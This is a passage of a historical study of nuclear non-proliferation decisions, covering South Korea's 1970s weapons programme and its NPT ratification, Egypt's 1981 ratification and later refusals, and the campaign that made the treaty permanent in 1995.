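President Park Chung Hee, a general who took power in 1961, had reasons to doubt that the United States would defend his country. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the presidential residence in Seoul, and two days later North Korea seized an American naval ship, the *Pueblo*. Washington spent a year negotiating for the crew's release. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided, over Park's strong objections, to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. The next year Nixon approached China without consulting Seoul. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified records, cites the historian Se Young Jang's finding that the troop withdrawal was "a major catalyst" for Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons.

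Accounts of when the programme began differ because it grew slowly. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a 1978 CIA study. A lone physicist, helped by an explosives technician, had worked on a bomb design at the defence ministry's research agency since 1972, but Park did not authorise a proper design effort until December 1974. By mid-1975 the programme, called Project 890, had separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. The nuclear team had about fifty scientists and technicians, and the CIA thought it quarrelsome and technically weak.

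The programme also needed plutonium, and American reactors were a poor source. South Korea was building its first nuclear power plant with an American company, and it would run on enriched uranium that only the United States could supply under the two countries' agreement. South Korea could not extract plutonium from the used fuel without American consent. Canada offered its CANDU power reactor, which runs on natural uranium, a fuel that many countries sell. Operators can refuel a CANDU while it is running, which makes it harder for inspectors to account for the plutonium. Canada also offered a smaller research reactor, the NRX, of the type India had used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. Meanwhile, Seoul was negotiating with a French company for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

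### Canada's condition and Park's decision

Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, drew on Korean, Canadian and American archives and found that South Korea decided to ratify the treaty before a March 1975 resolution in the US Congress to delay a loan for its second American reactor. Several scholars credit that resolution with the ratification because South Korea ratified soon afterwards. Many accounts credit the United States more broadly, and the Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) still attributes the ratification to American leverage over technical cooperation.

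Canada had not cared much about the treaty at first. In August 1973 its ambassador asked about ratification while trying to sell the two reactors as a package, and accepted the answer that Seoul had no immediate plans to ratify. By early May 1974 the two governments had nearly finished an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Then India tested a nuclear device, and in June Canada demanded control over any plutonium South Korea might make from its reactors. The Canadian ambassador hinted that a loan of about 570 million Canadian dollars might depend on Seoul's answer. South Korea's atomic research institute objected, but the cabinet accepted the new terms in July.

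In November the South Korean foreign minister, Kim Dong-jo, told his Canadian counterpart, Allan MacEachen, that he "might" ask his government to ratify the treaty if the sale required it. On 12 December Canada's cabinet left the treaty out of its terms, partly because ministers feared losing the sale to the Americans, but it reversed that decision a week later.

| Date | Ottawa and Seoul | Washington |
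| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 December 1974 | Canada's cabinet makes ratification a condition of the CANDU sale | Intelligence agencies are studying the Korean programme |
| 6 January 1975 | MacEachen writes to Seoul about the sale and asks about ratification | |
| 20 January | Canada's ambassador says Ottawa will reconsider the sale if Seoul refuses | |
| 23–24 January | Korean ministers recommend ratification | The State Department tells Canada that it has not made ratification a condition of any dealings with Seoul |
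| February | Prime Minister Kim Jong-pil approves the recommendation | On 28 February the State Department is "actively considering" pressure |
| 4 March | | Kissinger instructs the embassy to press for ratification |
| 7 March | Park approves | A senator introduces the resolution to delay the reactor loan |
| 10 March | | A House member introduces a similar resolution |
| 19 March | The National Assembly approves the treaty | |
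| 23 April | South Korea deposits its ratification | |

By Jang's chronology, the loan resolution probably did not cause Park's decision to ratify. Seoul is fourteen hours ahead of Washington, so Park had probably decided before the Senate met on 7 March. Congress never passed the resolution, which asked only to delay the loan while members reviewed nuclear exports in general. Also on 7 March, the State Department told its embassy in Seoul that approval of the loan did not depend on ratification.

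Kissinger's instruction of 4 March is harder to dismiss, since it came three days before Park's approval. But Jang found no evidence that the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, met Park between the instruction and the approval, and the ministers and the prime minister had already agreed. On 26 February a Canadian diplomat had told the Americans that Park had decided to ratify, largely because of the reactor sale. O'Mahoney adds a small piece of evidence from Vienna, where South Korea's mission to the IAEA suddenly began asking about the treaty's safeguards in mid-January. The mission had met every earlier mention of the treaty with what the American ambassador there called a "blank stare".

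Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, write that the United States and Canada together pressed South Korea to ratify, although they accept that American influence over its nuclear programme was limited before the summer of 1975. American diplomats had asked for ratification several times, but only Canada attached a penalty to refusing, and its condition reached Seoul before the Americans had settled on a policy.

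The reactor sale may not have been the ministers' only motive, because their third recommendation to Park was to ratify the treaty whether or not the heavy-water reactors went ahead. The foreign ministry had argued that refusing to ratify could harm relations with Canada and make other countries more suspicious of South Korea's nuclear plans. Such suspicion was a practical problem for a government that was hiding a weapons programme and needed foreign suppliers, so this evidence supports the status explanation only weakly.

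South Korea's wish for its neighbours to ratify too explains why it delayed ratification better than it explains why it eventually ratified. South Korean officials had long justified waiting by pointing to China and North Korea, both outside the treaty, and Kim told MacEachen that nobody in his region had ratified. None of those neighbours had ratified when Park changed his mind.

### Why the programme outlived ratification

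South Korea signed the contract for the French reprocessing plant on 12 April 1975, after its National Assembly had approved the treaty and eleven days before depositing its ratification. The treaty does not forbid reprocessing under inspection, and the government described the plant as a research facility. In September the IAEA approved safeguards for it. Burr thinks Park may have hoped to take steps towards a bomb in secret, or to bluff his way past the inspectors, and that he would have had to renounce the treaty before taking the final steps.

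Membership even gave Seoul an argument against American pressure. When Sneider asked Seoul in September to cancel the plant, the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, replied that Japan was doing the same thing without having joined the treaty. The State Department's science bureau doubted how far the United States could legitimately push "an NPT party" to give up a small plant that was not inconsistent with peaceful aims. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975) recorded this objection but recommended more pressure.

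The memorandum proposed warning Seoul that if it went ahead, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits. It ruled out threatening the alliance or cutting off fuel already under contract. Habib and Lord thought Park was resisting because he wanted a nuclear option in case American protection lapsed, and because he expected other suppliers to step in if the United States refused.

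France, the most important of those suppliers, stopped being available. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with French missiles but did not want to anger the French nuclear agency by cancelling the contract himself, so he delayed his approval to give Washington time to press Seoul. Canada also withheld its signature from the reactor agreement. In January 1976 South Korea cancelled the French contract, and Canada signed on 26 January. Kissinger and MacEachen agreed that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

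That is why some accounts say the programme ended in early 1976. One is *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008), a newspaper report on newly opened foreign ministry files. But the missile team kept working and had more than 250 members by mid-1976. Park did not suspend Project 890 until December.

Historians disagree about what persuaded Park. Hayes and Moon mainly credit demonstrations of American commitment. In August 1975 the American defence secretary James Schlesinger met Park to discuss South Korea's defence, and American commanders adopted a war plan for a rapid offensive into the North. A year later, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border, the United States sent warships and flew bombers on practice runs within range of North Korean radar. American officials had also warned that the weapons programme threatened the alliance itself, and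 the military had threatened to end support for South Korean nuclear power. O'Mahoney cites research that gives more weight to such threats and to the programme's technical failures. The same government offered the reassurance and made the threats in the same months, so it is hard to tell from the records which mattered more.

Park did not give up the option for good. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and a division of troops, and South Korea resumed its missile work that September. The CIA reported in 1978 that it had no evidence of current work on bomb design or reprocessing. It expected South Korea's later nuclear choices to depend most on whether its leaders trusted the American commitment and how close they thought the North Korean threat was.

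South Korea was a member of the treaty throughout the last twenty months of Project 890, so membership alone did not stop the programme. Joining did place the country's nuclear material under inspection, and it meant that Park could not complete a bomb openly without a diplomatic crisis. But to stop the programme, the allies still had to deny South Korea the plant and convince Park that he could rely on American troops.

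### Public support and the Washington Declaration

In February 2023, The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* reported a survey finding that nearly 77 percent of South Koreans believed the country needed to develop its own nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk Yeol had recently raised the possibility himself. Believing that a bomb is necessary does not necessarily mean wanting to leave the treaty, and the figure does not show what consequences people would accept.

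Yoon's government sought firmer American protection, and on 26 April 2023 Yoon and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration. The United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea about any use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula. The two governments created a Nuclear Consultative Group to discuss nuclear planning, and Biden promised more visible deployments, including a visit by a submarine armed with nuclear missiles. In the declaration, Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT and to its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

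South Korea, like West Germany through NATO in 1969, gained a larger part in planning while the American president kept the decision to fire. The declaration put the promise of protection next to a renewed commitment to the treaty, and so came close to openly exchanging one for the other. But it was a political statement, and a later president could let it lapse without breaking a treaty.

### Submarines, fuel and enrichment

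Under Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, South Korea has sought more nuclear technology while staying in the treaty. It wants conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines and the right to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. The treaty prohibits none of these. President Donald Trump approved the submarines in the autumn of 2025, according to Space War's *What we know about S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine plans* (2025). Formal talks to carry out the 2025 summit agreements opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026, according to Park's *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (2026). A week later, a South Korean foreign ministry official said both governments regarded the submarines as an important capability for the alliance, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US agree nuclear subs would serve as key alliance capability* (2026).

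In September 2026 Lee and Trump met for about half an hour at the United Nations and discussed South Korea's planned nuclear submarines, enrichment and reprocessing, according to the Turkish news report *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (Sabah, 2026). On 6 November South Korea's defence procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first vessel in the late 2030s. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Seoul still had no American fuel for the project. The government was seeking a separate military agreement under American atomic energy law, and officials expected closer scrutiny from Congress.

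Enrichment would also bring South Korea closer to a weapon without breaking the treaty, since the same machines can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer, material for bombs. Some advocates make this argument openly. *It’s Time to Revise the ROK-U.S. Nuclear Agreement*, an opinion article in The National Interest, proposes changing the agreement well before it is due for renegotiation in 2035, so that South Korea would have the means to build a bomb without leaving the NPT. Italy hedged in this way in the early 1970s. Hedging lets South Korean politicians respond to public opinion with much less harm to the country than withdrawal would cause.

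### Protection, fuel or reputation

Reputation is probably the weakest of the possible reasons for staying. Burr notes that South Korea lacked the strong anti-nuclear feeling found elsewhere, partly because many Koreans believed that the atomic bomb had helped to end Japanese colonial rule. An overwhelming majority of the public thinks a bomb is necessary, so it has hardly absorbed a norm against having one. Officials and commentators do value the country's record, but often for the benefits it can bring. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) called South Korea "a model member" of the treaty to argue that the United States should share its submarine technology.

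There is more direct evidence that fear of losing fuel and trade gives South Korea a reason to stay. Christopher Ford recalls in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that in 2008 South Korea and the United States jointly urged all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that left the treaty, and to require it to return or destroy what it had acquired as a member. Other governments never made this a binding rule, but South Korea's main partner has endorsed it, so a South Korean withdrawal would risk the penalty that Seoul itself proposed. The submarine talks give Washington further leverage. In June 2026 Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state, warned that talk of a South Korean bomb could complicate them (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

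American protection reduces what Verdier calls *z*, the value of a bomb to South Korea, while the threat to fuel and trade raises *d*, the penalty for leaving the treaty. The two effects are hard to separate because the United States could withdraw its protection as well as fuel and trade if South Korea built a bomb. The 1970s allow a rough comparison, because South Korea depended on foreign nuclear suppliers throughout the decade, but Park's interest in weapons rose when American troops left and revived when Carter planned to withdraw more. Park wanted weapons largely because he doubted American protection, though his dependence on suppliers limited what he could do.

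The same division probably holds now. Public support for a bomb suggests that the American umbrella does not fully reassure South Koreans, so the likely loss of fuel, trade and American cooperation better explains why governments have not acted on that support. Those losses deter a government only while it thinks the country can survive without a bomb. Ford, who wants states to face serious consequences for almost any withdrawal, accepts that South Korea might have a sound case for leaving if American guarantees collapsed and it faced an overwhelming threat of invasion.

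## Egypt, which joined while Israel stayed out

South Korean officials had justified waiting by pointing to neighbours outside the treaty. Egypt had a stronger case for waiting, because Israel, the rival it feared most, was outside and probably already had nuclear weapons. Egypt signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the first day it could, but then delayed ratification, citing Israel's failure to sign. It ratified in February 1981, although Israel had not joined and still has not. Egypt's decision must therefore have depended on more than what Israel did.

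### Nasser's attempts to get a bomb

In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser warned that if Israel acquired nuclear weapons, Egypt would secure them "at any costs", according to NTI's *Egypt Nuclear Overview*. His government repeatedly tried to buy a large reactor and insisted on the heavy-water type that Sweden had based its weapons plans on.

Egypt could not get the foreign help it sought to build nuclear weapons. It reportedly asked the Soviet Union for nuclear arms in 1965 and China in 1967, and both refused (Gregory 1995, *Egypt's Nuclear Program*). *Egypt*, Selim's chapter on the country's nuclear decisions, describes how Nasser wrote to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, after the 1967 war with Israel and reminded him of a promise to share nuclear knowledge with African and Asian countries. Zhou answered that the Egyptians would have to do it themselves. Nasser's science adviser, Salah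 Hedayat, wanted to do that by building a reactor to make plutonium and a plant to extract it. The plan failed partly because Libya, which had at first supported it, fell out with Egypt in the early 1970s and never provided the money.

In Verdier's terms, Egypt put a high value on the bomb (*z*) but faced a very high cost of building one (*c*). NTI's *Egypt* dates the end of its weapons efforts to 1973, so in 1981 Egypt gave up an option rather than a working programme. Selim suggests the ambition lasted longer. In this account, President Anwar Sadat sped up plans for nuclear power in 1975 mainly because Israelis had hinted that they might use a nuclear bomb in a future war, and Egyptian officials thought a power programme might somehow yield weapons.

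### Peace with Israel and the search for reactors

During the 1970s Sadat moved Egypt from the Soviet side of the Cold War to the American one. In March 1979, after American mediation, he signed a peace treaty with Israel, and the United States became Egypt's main supplier of arms and aid.

Over the same years Egypt was trying to buy Western reactors. Its power ministry wanted eight plants to supply 40 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, according to Multinational Monitor's *Egypt Moves into Nuclear Arena* (1981). The United States offered Egypt reactors in 1974, and the two governments initialled an agreement in August 1976. It would have required Egypt to accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought and to keep all the resulting plutonium outside the country. In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring buyers of American reactors to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Egypt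 rejected this requirement, which Selim describes as a demand for inspection by the United States itself. France had also initialled a reactor sale but was reluctant to complete it, mainly because Egypt had not ratified the NPT.

| Date | Relations with Israel | Reactors | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1968 | A year after the 1967 war | | Egypt signs |
| 1974 | | The United States offers reactors | Egypt begins asking the UN for a nuclear-weapon-free Middle East |
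| 1978 | Camp David accords | Egypt rejects the new American terms | |
| 1979 | Peace treaty | Talks with the American company Westinghouse stop | |
| December 1980 | Israel joins in a UN resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone | | |
| February 1981 | | France agrees to sell two reactors | Egypt ratifies |
| June 1981 | Israel bombs a reactor in Iraq | The United States signs a nuclear agreement with Egypt | |

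According to Selim, Egyptian officials hesitated for almost five years because they feared that ratifying would rule out a bomb. They decided that staying out would be worse, because Egypt would lose its nuclear power programme, and with it the technology and materials that might one day help it "redress the balance of power with Israel". Some officials therefore seem to have seen membership as a way of hedging, much as Italy's critics of the treaty did after they lost the argument over ratification.

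Egypt's ratification process was unusually quick. Ratifying also gave Egypt a way out of the dispute over inspections, because it could accept IAEA inspectors at all its plants without having to accept American ones.

### The reasons Egypt gave

Egypt completed its ratification on 22 February 1981 and deposited it in London four days later with a long statement. Its UN ambassador, Esmat Abdel Meguid, sent the statement to the Secretary-General with a covering letter, which the UN published as *Letter dated 26 February 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt* (1981).

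Egypt began by saying that it was about to build nuclear power plants and felt justified in expecting help from industrialised countries under Article IV, especially since it was accepting safeguards. It also reminded the nuclear powers of their promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

Most of the rest of the document was complaint. Egypt expressed strong dissatisfaction that the superpowers had failed to stop the arms race, and demanded a permanent ban on nuclear tests. It also said that Resolution 255, the Security Council's 1968 promise of help to threatened members, gave states without nuclear weapons no genuine guarantee. A government that joined for the disarmament bargain would hardly have declared, in the document by which it joined, that the other side had not kept its word.

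Egypt turned to the Middle East last in its statement, without naming Israel. It said that joining served its vital national interests insofar as the treaty curbed the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly in the Middle East. The translation in the UN Treaty Series is firmer, with "supreme national interests" instead of "vital" ones and "provided" instead of "insofar as". Egypt did not present this as a formal reservation, but the wording echoed the treaty's withdrawal clause and so gave Egypt a ground for leaving later.

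Two months later Nabil Elaraby, the deputy head of Egypt's UN mission, gave another reason. He wrote in *Establishment of a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in the Region of the Middle East* (United Nations, 1981) that a General Assembly resolution of December 1980 had encouraged Egypt to ratify. The Assembly had called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East every year since 1974, on Egypt's initiative, but this was the first time that no state objected. The resolution urged all the parties concerned to join the NPT and invited them to declare that, until the zone existed, they would refrain on a reciprocal basis from acquiring nuclear weapons.

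This was the closest Egypt came to reciprocity from Israel, which had not opposed a resolution but had not promised to join the treaty or accept inspection. In July 1981 a British minister still listed Israel among the states that had neither signed nor acceded to the treaty, along with Algeria and Saudi Arabia (Hansard, 1981). The resolution probably mattered most as a justification for joining. The Arab League had suspended Egypt over its peace treaty with Israel, so Sadat could hardly announce that he was giving up the nuclear option because relations with Israel had improved or because Washington wanted him to. He could say that Egypt was acting first to bring about a nuclear-free region.

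### Peace, reactors or American influence

Peace lowered the value of a bomb to Egypt, because a war with Israel had become much less likely. In *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, a research memo that includes Egypt among its four cases, Herzog argues that a state may sign a treaty to send a signal, but ratifies only when its region is stable and it has protection against serious threats. Egypt fits this well, since it signed a year after a war with Israel and ratified two years after making peace. But Egypt did not ratify as soon as it made peace. Later in 1979 it was still refusing the American terms, and according to Selim, officials were thinking about Israel's advantage right up to the decision.

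In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, an NPT member. Egypt nevertheless went ahead with its inspection agreement, which came into force on 30 June 1982, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Egypt and the Agency* (1983).

The need for reactors explains the timing better. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian ambassador, said in 1995 that Egypt had decided to ratify because it wanted to invest heavily in nuclear power and because of the 1980 resolution. FAS's *Egypt*, a country profile, gives the power programme as Egypt's only goal in ratifying. Suppliers responded quickly. France agreed to sell two reactors in the month of ratification, the United States signed its nuclear agreement on 29 June, and West Germany initialled a deal to sell two more in September. The preamble to the American agreement, the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government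 of the United States of America* and Egypt, begins by stating that both countries are parties to the NPT.

Gregory cites an Egyptian writer, Fathi Ali Husayn, who traces the decision to a recommendation by parliament that Egypt sign whatever agreements it needed to obtain nuclear technology. Selim thinks parliament merely endorsed a programme that Sadat and a small council had adopted years earlier. Either way, the Egyptians who wanted reactors knew that Egypt would have to join the treaty to get them.

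Italy and Japan had ratified largely to keep supplies they already received. Egypt had only a small Soviet research reactor and wanted supplies it did not yet have, so its case is closer to the peaceful-use bargain. It is not a pure example, because Washington had been willing to sell to Egypt without ratification in 1976, and the suppliers made treaty membership a condition of sale only afterwards.

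Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that American diplomacy was decisive in Egypt's joining the treaty, although she accepts that domestic economic interests fit parts of the case. Her book chapter, *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT* (Gibbons, 2022), also covers Japan, Indonesia and Cuba. She discounts security as an explanation because, by her definition, a state joins for security if its neighbours or adversaries do the same, and Israel had not joined.

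A journal review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the book that contains the chapter, objects that this definition is too narrow. Egypt wanted American military aid, which could change the regional balance of power. The objection is a good one, because a government that joins to please the country that arms it may be acting for security as much as from deference, even if its rival has not joined.

Gibbons's sources also make Egyptian motives hard to see. In *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), a discussion of her book, Michal Onderco notes that she works mostly from American archives, which often lack the views of the countries Washington was trying to persuade. Nicholas Miller argues in the same discussion that she understates coercion, and he mentions threats to Egypt, though he seems to mean the 1995 campaign. Gibbons concedes in her reply that private requests from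 senior American officials can have a coercive effect.

In 1981 the clearest American pressure on Egypt was the refusal to sell it reactors until it ratified the treaty, and France set the same condition for its own sale. American influence therefore came largely through reactor supply. Peace with Israel made ratification tolerable, and the suppliers' terms probably determined its timing.

### Staying without the reactors

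Egypt did not get its reactors. In April 1983 it invited bids for two plants at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast west of Alexandria, and required the bidders to arrange finance for the imported part. The American companies expected a loan from the US Export-Import Bank, but the bank doubted that Egypt would repay it. Framatome, the French builder, withdrew in 1986 because it could not get export credit guarantees. After the Chernobyl accident that April the government postponed construction, and in 1987 it cancelled the tender. President Hosni Mubarak said in 1992 that he would not leave Egyptians with the debt.

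Egyptian officials blamed suppliers for slowing the country's nuclear programme. At the 1985 review conference Abdel Meguid, by then foreign minister, complained about exporters who imposed limits beyond the IAEA's safeguards. Gregory found that lack of money, weak political support and worries about safety had held the programme back much more than export controls had. Article IV supported Egypt's claim to buy technology but did not oblige anyone to lend it the money.

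If Egypt had belonged to the treaty only to get reactors, it had a good excuse to leave by 1987, but it stayed. Leaving would have endangered its relations with Washington and made other states suspect that it wanted a bomb, and it had neither a weapons programme to return to nor the money for one. Membership also gave Egypt a forum for pressing Israel. At the 1985 conference it proposed that members promise immediate help to any party whose inspected nuclear plants were attacked. The conference agreed only that such an attack would create a situation in which the Security Council would have to act immediately. This wording closely followed Resolution 255, which Egypt had called inadequate four years earlier.

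### What Egypt has refused since

Egypt has complied with a treaty that Israel rejects, but it has resisted almost every addition to it. The most important is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed how much inspectors could miss. Washington has promoted the protocol ever since. It approached Egypt, among other governments (Gibbons 2022, *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement*), but Egypt refused. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, attributes Egypt's uneven response to American leadership to regional security, domestic politics and its position as a leader of the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states outside the Cold War alliances.

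Egyptian officials argue that members should not accept more limits while Israel accepts none. They also defend the treaty's original terms against later additions. Nabil Fahmy, then ambassador in Washington, told an interviewer for the Arms Control Association's *The Middle East and Nonproliferation* that Egypt opposed any attempt to restrict members' right to make their own nuclear fuel. He said that whether a country should use that right was a separate question.

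Egypt has also held back from other arms treaties. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests and the treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free Africa, but it has ratified neither. Egypt is one of 44 states that must ratify the test ban before it can enter into force. It has not signed the convention that bans chemical weapons, and has long tied that refusal to Israel's absence from the NPT. Regional reciprocity thus explains Egypt's refusals since 1981 much better than it explains why Egypt ratified the NPT that year.

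Egypt has also used the NPT's conferences to protest. Steinberg (1996) describes a long Egyptian campaign over Israel before and during the 1995 conference, which adopted a resolution on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Before the 2010 conference the Stimson Center, an American research institute, worried that Egypt might lead the Arab states in holding the treaty hostage to the behaviour of a non-member. Egypt risks little by protesting this way, and it has to attend the conferences to do so. In July 2024 it again criticised the nuclear-weapon states for procrastinating, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. It has voted for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but attended its members' 2023 meeting only as an observer.

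### The Russian reactors

*Egypt's Quest for a Nuclear Future* (Taha, 2021) describes how Egypt finally found a seller in 2015, when it agreed with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, to build a power station at El Dabaa. Russia is also lending the money, which removed the obstacle of the 1980s. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Egypt will eventually repay $70.3 billion, or about $3.2 billion a year, and reports that an official of Egypt's nuclear power authority admitted the country lacked enough experts to run the station. In April 2026 NTI counted four power reactors under construction and still listed Egypt as a supporter of a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

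The Russian deal helps separate the effect of American influence from that of reactor supply. The United States and its allies mostly require buyers to accept the Additional Protocol, which allows stricter inspections, but Russia and China agreed to help with El Dabaa although Egypt had refused the protocol, as Gibbons noted in 2021. In 1981 the sellers Egypt wanted insisted that it ratify the NPT, and it did. By 2015 Egypt could buy reactors without accepting the protocol, and it has not accepted it, even though it still receives American military aid and Washington still wants it to. The comparison is imperfect because refusing extra inspections harms a country's reputation much less than refusing to join the NPT, but it suggests that American influence was strongest when Egypt could not get what it wanted from anyone else.

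## The 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent

In 1995 Egypt and other dissatisfied members had an unusually good chance to protest, because the treaty's first 25 years were over and its members had to decide how long it would last. A short extension would have let the dissatisfied states press the nuclear-weapon states again later. On 11 May, at a conference in New York, the members made the treaty permanent without a vote. They also accepted a set of promises with no legal force.

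### The choice in Article X

Several industrial countries, including West Germany, Italy and Switzerland, had opposed a permanent treaty in the 1960s because they would not renounce nuclear weapons forever. The Swiss government wrote in 1967 that states without the bomb should not be "tying their hands indefinitely". Article X therefore left the decision to the 1995 conference, which could make the treaty permanent or extend it for one more fixed period or a series of them. An American arms control official recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, that the members could have extended it by a single day. The decision required a majority of all members, so staying away had the same effect as voting against.

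The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reports that many states had reservations about making the treaty permanent because they saw the five-yearly reviews and a periodic decision on whether to extend it as their only leverage over the nuclear powers.

That leverage was probably weaker than it looked. Thomas Graham, the lawyer who later led the American campaign, had argued in 1989 that if the conference reached no decision, the treaty would continue until the members agreed otherwise. Article X does not cover a failed conference, so other governments could have disputed this, but if he was right, states that blocked a decision might have gained nothing. Letting the treaty lapse would also have released each member's neighbours and rivals from their promises. South Africa's foreign minister told the conference that a weaker treaty would severely endanger the security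 of countries like his own.

### What the reluctant governments wanted

Indonesia, which chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, said that an indefinite extension would create a "permanent division of the world into nuclear haves and have-nots". Indonesia and its allies proposed extending the treaty for rolling periods of 25 years. Malaysia, one of the allies, explained that this would in practice have kept the treaty in force indefinitely, while giving members a legal basis for reviewing whether the nuclear powers had kept their promises.

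Mexico was among the non-aligned states that blocked a final document at the 1990 review conference because the text did not press hard enough for a ban on nuclear tests. In 1995 Mexico accepted extension, but as a means to disarmament, and submitted its own draft. Egypt wanted a limited extension for as long as Israel stayed outside the treaty. South Africa favoured extension by rolling periods until shortly before the 1995 conference.

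By the 5 May deadline, the conference had received three proposals. Canada submitted one for indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more joined later. Indonesia's proposal eventually had 14 sponsors, and Mexico was the only sponsor of its own, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). The treaty had 178 members, so a majority was 90 votes, and the sponsors of Canada's proposal were enough to pass it.

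### Washington's campaign

Eighteen months before the decision, almost nobody expected the treaty to become permanent. Graham told Onderco (2017), in *Oral History Interview with Thomas Graham*, that everyone he consulted thought it impossible, and that only 50 or 60 states supported it in the spring of 1994. He said he planned the campaign himself because other agencies were paying little attention. The United States would vote only for indefinite extension, even if it lost. Graham distrusted the disarmament ambassadors in Geneva, who he thought tended to help one another more than they represented their governments, so he spoke to ministers in their capitals. He believed he had visited 57 countries.

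Graham mostly argued that a permanent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons was good for everyone. He also pointed out that reactors run for decades and that hospitals use nuclear equipment, so countries that relied on either needed a treaty that would last. He let governments know that the United States cared a great deal, and that they should listen if they wanted to "stay on our good side". He toured a Nairobi hospital that had equipment from the IAEA, and newspapers covered the visit. But Kenya sponsored none of the three proposals, and its delegate said on 11 May that he had hoped the treaty would be extended in 25-year periods.

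Graham worried most that the non-aligned states, which made up most of the treaty's members, would adopt a formal common position. In his account, three ambassadors from the movement's previous, current and next chair countries ran it, and other members feared retaliation if they disobeyed. The non-aligned states met at Bandung in Indonesia during the second week of the conference, where South Africa and Benin, which France had persuaded, objected to Indonesia's proposed position. The states adopted no common position, so each government could decide for itself.

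Washington also tried to raise attendance. Only 84 of 140 members had come in 1990, so it proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states have permanent missions. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how Washington encouraged several Pacific microstates to join in time to vote. The US Department of Energy, which builds American nuclear warheads, paid for a representative of Palau to fly in.

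More senior American officials put pressure on the larger countries. According to the *New York Times*, President Bill Clinton sent "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico. Just before the conference, his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, remarked on the American-led aid package that had recently saved Mexico's economy. John Holum, the head of the arms control agency, said that the extension was "not one we'll forget about". When Venezuela backed down from its proposal to extend the treaty for only five years, its ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned in protest.

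Delegates disagreed about how much this pressure mattered. In *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh 1995), interviews made soon afterwards, Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, accepted that powerful countries had applied pressure but called the idea of a massive power play "simplistic, unduly cynical, and simply wrong". Craig and colleagues reply that the envoy of a close American ally would have felt little of it. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, wrote of a campaign of "friendly persuasion", putting the phrase in quotation marks himself.

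### South Africa's conditions

Graham thought South Africa was the most important state to win over. It was the only country to have given up a nuclear arsenal of its own, Nelson Mandela was its president, and it would soon chair the Non-Aligned Movement. Graham asked the State Department whom Mandela might listen to, and officials there suggested Henry Kissinger or Colin Powell, the retired general. Powell signed a letter that Graham had drafted, but Graham never learned what effect it had.

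Around January 1995 the South African ambassador came to see Graham and Holum. He said that after a long argument inside the governing African National Congress, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki had decided to support a permanent treaty, provided the United States accepted terms that would unite richer and poorer countries. From then on Graham was sure of a majority.

South Africa's reasons for the change are hard to separate. It needed foreign investment and good relations with Washington, and one of its delegates asked how a government could avoid seeming to have "caved in" when its own interests led it to the American position. But Graham said that the United States had not been arguing for the conditions South Africa attached to its support, so those conditions were South Africa's own, even if American influence helped bring about the support itself.

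### How the package came together

The terms were a set of principles by which members could judge progress, and a stronger review process. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) credits Indonesia as well as South Africa with tying these terms to the extension. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, negotiated the texts with representatives of the main groups of states. He wanted to avoid a vote because it would have shown how divided the members were.

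| Part | What members obtained | What some had wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger review process | Preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, and reviews that also set future goals | A fresh decision on the treaty's life every 25 years |
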